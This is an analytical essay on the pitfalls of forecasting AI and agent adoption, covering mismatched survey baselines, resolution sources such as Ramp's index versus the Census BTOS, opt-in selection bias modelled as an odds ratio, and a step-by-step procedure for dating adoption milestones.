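Forecasting platforms and expert panels must name in advance the data that will decide each question, so their inputs are easier to trace. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of 339 experts on AI, economics and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers to a question about the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist. A future edition of the St. Louis Fed's study, which uses the RPS, will settle that question. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market on the same question, the experts' median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030.

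FRI told the experts that the share in September 2024 was 2%. The figure came from an early version of the St. Louis Fed's paper, but the question's background text gave a range of 1.3 to 5.4%, with a midpoint of 3.4%. A later version of the paper raised the midpoint to 4.1%. The experts therefore predicted a ninefold increase from the baseline they saw, but only a little over a fourfold increase from the revised one. Their median for the end of 2025 was slightly below the level the survey now shows for 2024.

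It is unclear what the experts would have predicted from the right baseline. They would still have said 18% if they were forecasting a level, but 37% if they were forecasting a ninefold increase from 4.1%. The latest data fit the lower figure better. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of hours rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 28% a year. At that rate, it would reach about 19% at the end of 2030.

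The low baseline probably hurt the cautious forecasts more. The median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9% in 2030, and the public's median was 10%. If growth continues at 28% a year, the share will pass 9% in late 2027 and 10% in early 2028.

This question is also a poor measure of autonomy, because it counts people's working time. Suppose an employee uses AI in 6 of every 100 hours, and an agent then completely takes over the work she did in 5 of those hours. If she fills the time with work that doesn't involve AI, her share falls from 6% to 1%, even though AI is doing more on its own.

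A change of source could decide the outcome of another FRI question, on what share of US adults will use AI for companionship every day. The baseline of 6% comes from a NORC poll, but if no suitable poll exists when the question is resolved, FRI will run its own survey on a platform such as CloudResearch or Prolific, which recruit volunteers. If daily users were twice as likely as others to take part, a true rate of 6% would appear as 11%, and forecasters who had expected rapid growth would seem to have been right.

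Some forecasting questions ask about one population but are resolved with data from another. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the overall artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption rate*, which the site posted for The Economist, asked about adoption "by US businesses" in April 2026 but used Ramp's index, which covers Ramp's own customers. The answer was 50.6%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. The official BTOS rate was 19.8% in early May. Someone who knew the national rate but overlooked the use of Ramp's index would have chosen "less than 25%". The site's forecasters had given that answer a 7% chance, which they lowered to 2% over the following month, so most of them evidently knew they were predicting Ramp's figure, though readers who saw only the title may not have known this.

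The source matters even more for a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the share of businesses that will use AI in at least five functions in 2029, which 10 forecasters estimated at 63.5%. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 56% of respondents to McKinsey's latest survey already reported AI in three or more functions, so 63.5% for five or more would be a plausible increase. In the BTOS supplement, 18% of firms used AI, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer functions. At most 8% of all firms can therefore have used it in four or more, and reaching 63.5% by 2029 would require an eightfold rise. Another Metaculus question (2025), about the percentage of business leaders who will describe their deployment of AI as "mature", has an estimate of 75.4% from only three forecasters, and the answer also depends on each leader's idea of maturity.

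### Whether a biased series still shows the right trend

Whether an opt-in poll that gets the level wrong can still show the right trend depends on how selection changes over time. Suppose the share of people who use agents, p, follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that forecasters commonly fit to adoption. The odds of use then grow at a constant rate r:

p / (1 − p) = e^(r(t − t₀))

where t₀ is the date at which half the population uses agents. If users are R times as likely as non-users to answer the survey, the measured odds are R times the true odds. Taking logarithms gives

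ln(measured odds) = ln(R) + r(t − t₀)

If R stays constant, it changes the height of this line but not its slope, so the survey gives the right growth rate, r, but dates every level ln(R)/r years too early. If R = 3 and the odds double every year, r is ln(2), or 0.69, and every date is 1.6 years too early.

| R | Odds double every 6 months | Odds double every year | Odds double every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
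| 1.5 | 0.3 years early | 0.6 years early | 1.2 years early |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

This result is fairly reassuring for fast-growing technologies, but it holds only if the analyst measures growth in odds and R stays constant. The choice of unit alone can change which series seems to grow faster. By Allen's figures, the RPS rate for workers rose by 9.7 percentage points in the year to November 2025, while the BTOS rate for firms rose by 3.9 points in the year to September. In relative terms, the BTOS rate grew faster, by 68% compared with 31% for the RPS. The odds also grew faster in the BTOS, by 76% compared with 53%.

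R is also likely to change. If it falls from 6 to 3 in a year while the true odds double, the measured odds stay the same. For example, true use could rise from 5% to 9.5% while the survey reported 24% both times. R could plausibly fall as a technology spreads, because later users are less enthusiastic about it and have less reason to volunteer for surveys about it. But R could also rise, for instance if a pollster starts recruiting through a technology newsletter.

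Careless answers distort the trend even if everyone's willingness to respond stays the same. If 2% of respondents say yes to everything and true use rises from 2% to 5%, the reported rate rises from 4% to 6.9%. The odds of use appear to grow 1.8-fold when they have actually grown 2.6-fold. This error shrinks as use becomes more common, so it matters most in the early years, when forecasters have little other data.

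Ramp's index and the BTOS allow a rough test with real data, assuming that the BTOS is correct and that selection explains the whole gap between them. The implied R was 4.0 in December 2025, 4.4 in March 2026, 4.6 in July and 3.9 in September. Over those nine months, the odds rose by about 45% in Ramp's data and 49% in the BTOS, which supports the argument that a biased sample can still measure a trend accurately.

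A forecaster using data only through July would have reached a different conclusion. Until then, the odds had been doubling every 1.1 years in Ramp's data and every 1.8 years in the BTOS. Starting from the BTOS rate of 21.6%, half of businesses would use AI by mid-2028 if growth matched Ramp's data and by late 2029 if it matched the BTOS. The agreement over nine months is therefore encouraging, but it could partly be luck.

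The starting month can matter as much. According to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026), the rate was 35% in March 2025 and 50.4% a year later, so the odds rose by 89%. Good Judgment Open gave Ramp's rate for April 2025 as 40.1%. The rate in April 2026 was 50.6%, so the odds rose by 53% over that year. Either adoption jumped by five points in one month or the two starting figures come from different versions of the index. Either way, a forecaster should not extrapolate from a single pair of months.

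### Plans and predictions that have come due

The BTOS asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in six months' time, so researchers can compare the answers with what happened. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, did this for 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their expectations.

At the end of 2025, over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to the trade news site TechInformed. But finance and professional services underestimated their own growth.

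The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that expectations of AI use were, on average, within 2 percentage points of later use. A forecast of no change would have been about as accurate in the year to September 2025, because AI use rose by only 3.9 points, or about 2 points every six months.

Businesses still don't seem to anticipate their use of AI accurately. Between December 2025 and May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. By early October, 24.6% were using it, so the spring expectations were already too low. Highfill and Samuels suggest that businesses may be learning to anticipate their use, but note that they need more data to confirm it.

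Even when the totals match, some firms may not have followed their plans. Suppose 18 of 100 firms use AI and four more plan to. If two of those four go ahead and two firms without plans also start, 22 firms will use AI, as the survey predicted, but half of the new adopters will not be the firms it predicted. This matters to a forecaster who wants to know which industries will deploy agents.

McKinsey's polls suggest that expectations are a less reliable guide for plans with larger consequences. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year. Tinkoff and colleagues report that about half that share said a year later that it had, which implies roughly 16%. In 2026, 39% expected reductions. If the same ratio holds, about 20% will report them in 2027. This correction is weakly supported, however, because it rests on one earlier comparison and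 most of the 2026 respondents had not answered in 2025.

The same survey offers an indirect check on plans for agents, since an organisation that runs a pilot presumably intends to expand it if it works. In 2025, 43% of respondents from large organisations said their organisations were experimenting with or piloting agents. A year later, the share scaling agents had risen by 13 percentage points. If no organisation had stopped scaling agents, about three in ten of those trials had led to wider use. Among smaller organisations, 37% were experimenting or piloting in 2025, but the share scaling agents hardly changed, so a forecaster who counted those pilots as future deployments would have been badly wrong.

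Other plans are too vague to check. PEX Network's *IEEE study* cites a late-2025 survey in which 40% of organisations used agents and 59% planned to invest in them within 12 months. Those 12 months are nearly over, but "invest" could mean buying a few subscriptions or creating a new department, and the 59% may include many organisations that already used agents. To test the plan, researchers would need to ask the same organisations what they had bought.

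Another forecast that has come due, from IDC (2025), predicted that 40% of all job roles at G2000 companies, a group of very large companies worldwide, would involve working with agents by 2026. McKinsey's data make this unlikely if "working with" means regular use at scale, because no business function had a rate of scaled agents above 12%, though that figure includes smaller organisations. If "working with" covers everyone whose office software contains an agent, the forecast was almost certain to come true.

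The annual State of AI Report made a clearer forecast in 2025, predicting that agents would complete 5% of a major retailer's online sales. Salesforce, which sells business software, later attributed $262 billion of worldwide holiday sales, about 20% of the total, to the influence of AI and agents. But agents still completed only a small fraction of transactions. A forecast of autonomous buying based on the 20% would mistakenly count purchases where AI only advised the shopper.

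### Why the number of users is a poor guide to autonomy

For autonomous deployment, the quantity of interest is usually how much work agents do without review. It is the product of several numbers:

unreviewed work = users × agents per user × hours per agent × share of work without review

Surveys of uptake measure only how many people use agents, but a few heavy users can account for most of the work, just as they account for most of the spending. If 99 employees each run one agent for an hour a day and one programmer runs 50 agents for 20 hours a day, the programmer's agents account for 1,000 of the 1,099 daily agent-hours.

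IDC expects the largest companies to use 10 times as many agents by 2027 but 1,000 times as many tokens and calls, or 100 times as many per agent. If that is roughly right, most of the growth in agents' work will come from heavier use of each agent.

In June 2026 Ramp said it was shifting its focus to spending per employee because the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Its own index was just over 50% that spring and, at its recent growth rate, would take about six years to reach 95%. The shift still makes sense for forecasting autonomy, because businesses can keep giving agents more work even after all of them have adopted AI.

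The share of work that agents do without review doesn't always rise or fall with the number of users. Companies often use agents before allowing them to act without approval. A survey by Gartner (2025) found that just 15% of IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, when many more companies were using agents of some kind. An administrator can also let agents act without approval before most employees have tried one. Employees may not wait for permission, and in Anthropic's logs, the most frequent users of its coding agent approve its actions automatically in over 40% of sessions.

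Suppose the share of staff who use agents rises from 20% to 40%, while the share of their agents' work that nobody reviews falls from 30% to 15%. If each user gives agents as much work as before, the amount of unreviewed work stays the same. A forecaster who tracked only the number of users would report that autonomy had doubled.

In April, Gartner (2026) published a survey of 469 chief executives and other senior leaders. According to Kaohoon International's *Gartner Survey Reveals 80% of CEOs Say AI Will Force Operational Capability Overhauls*, 27% expect their organisations to operate mainly without human intervention by the end of 2028, while 54% said their automation was currently limited to specific tasks. The 27% is nearly double the share of IT application leaders who were even considering fully autonomous agents in 2025. The two polls covered different groups and asked different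 questions, but IT staff would have to install these systems, so their caution is a reason to discount the executives' expectations.

### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster can't remove these errors but can keep them separate and let them widen the forecast:

1. Fix the quantity. State the population, the threshold, the unit and the date, and choose the survey that will settle the outcome. If that survey covers only one company's customers, forecast its result and the national rate separately.
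2. Take the starting level from a random sample that asked about this quantity, even if the sample is small or several months old.
3. Estimate growth from opt-in series and logs, which appear more often. Convert shares to odds, use several series, and check that their respondents, questions and methods have stayed the same.
4. Choose a range for R in the starting survey, and divide the measured odds by its lowest and highest values. Where a random sample and an opt-in series overlap more than once, check whether the R between them is changing.
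5. Calculate the date for each combination of R and growth rate, and publish the whole range.

One example is a forecast of the date by which 10% or 50% of US adults will have used an agent. The best starting level is the Ipsos poll of March 2026, which implies 4.5%, or odds of 0.047. No random sample has repeated the question, so the growth rate must come from other data. The share of GitHub projects with agent activity more than doubled in roughly half a year, which suggests that the odds could double every 0.6 years. The BTOS figures for AI in general up to July suggest a doubling time of 1.8 years. A range of 1 to 2 for R allows for some careless answers and for more selection than the same panel showed for vaccination.

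| Share of adults who have used an agent | R = 1, odds double every 0.6 years | R = 2, odds double every 0.6 years | R = 1, odds double every 1.8 years | R = 2, odds double every 1.8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Late 2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| 50% | Late 2028 | Mid-2029 | Early 2034 | Late 2035 |

Doubling R delays every target date by one doubling time, while slower growth delays distant targets much more than near ones. Uncertainty about selection therefore matters about as much as uncertainty about growth for the 10% target, but far less for the 50% target. A better sample would most improve forecasts for the next year or two, while repeating the same question would most improve longer-term forecasts.

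The ranges in the table are still too narrow because they depend on the assumption that everyone will eventually use an agent. If the ceiling is below 50%, which early data can't rule out, the second row has no date. A cautious forecaster might also try an R below 1, in case heavy users are too busy to answer polls.

A forecast of autonomous work is a product of several factors, and each needs the same treatment. If the number of users, the agents per user, the hours per agent and the share of work without review are each uncertain by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the forecast is uncertain by a factor of four. The errors may well be related, since people who run many agents probably also review less of what each one does. If all four factors were too high by a factor of two, the forecast would be 16 times the true figure.
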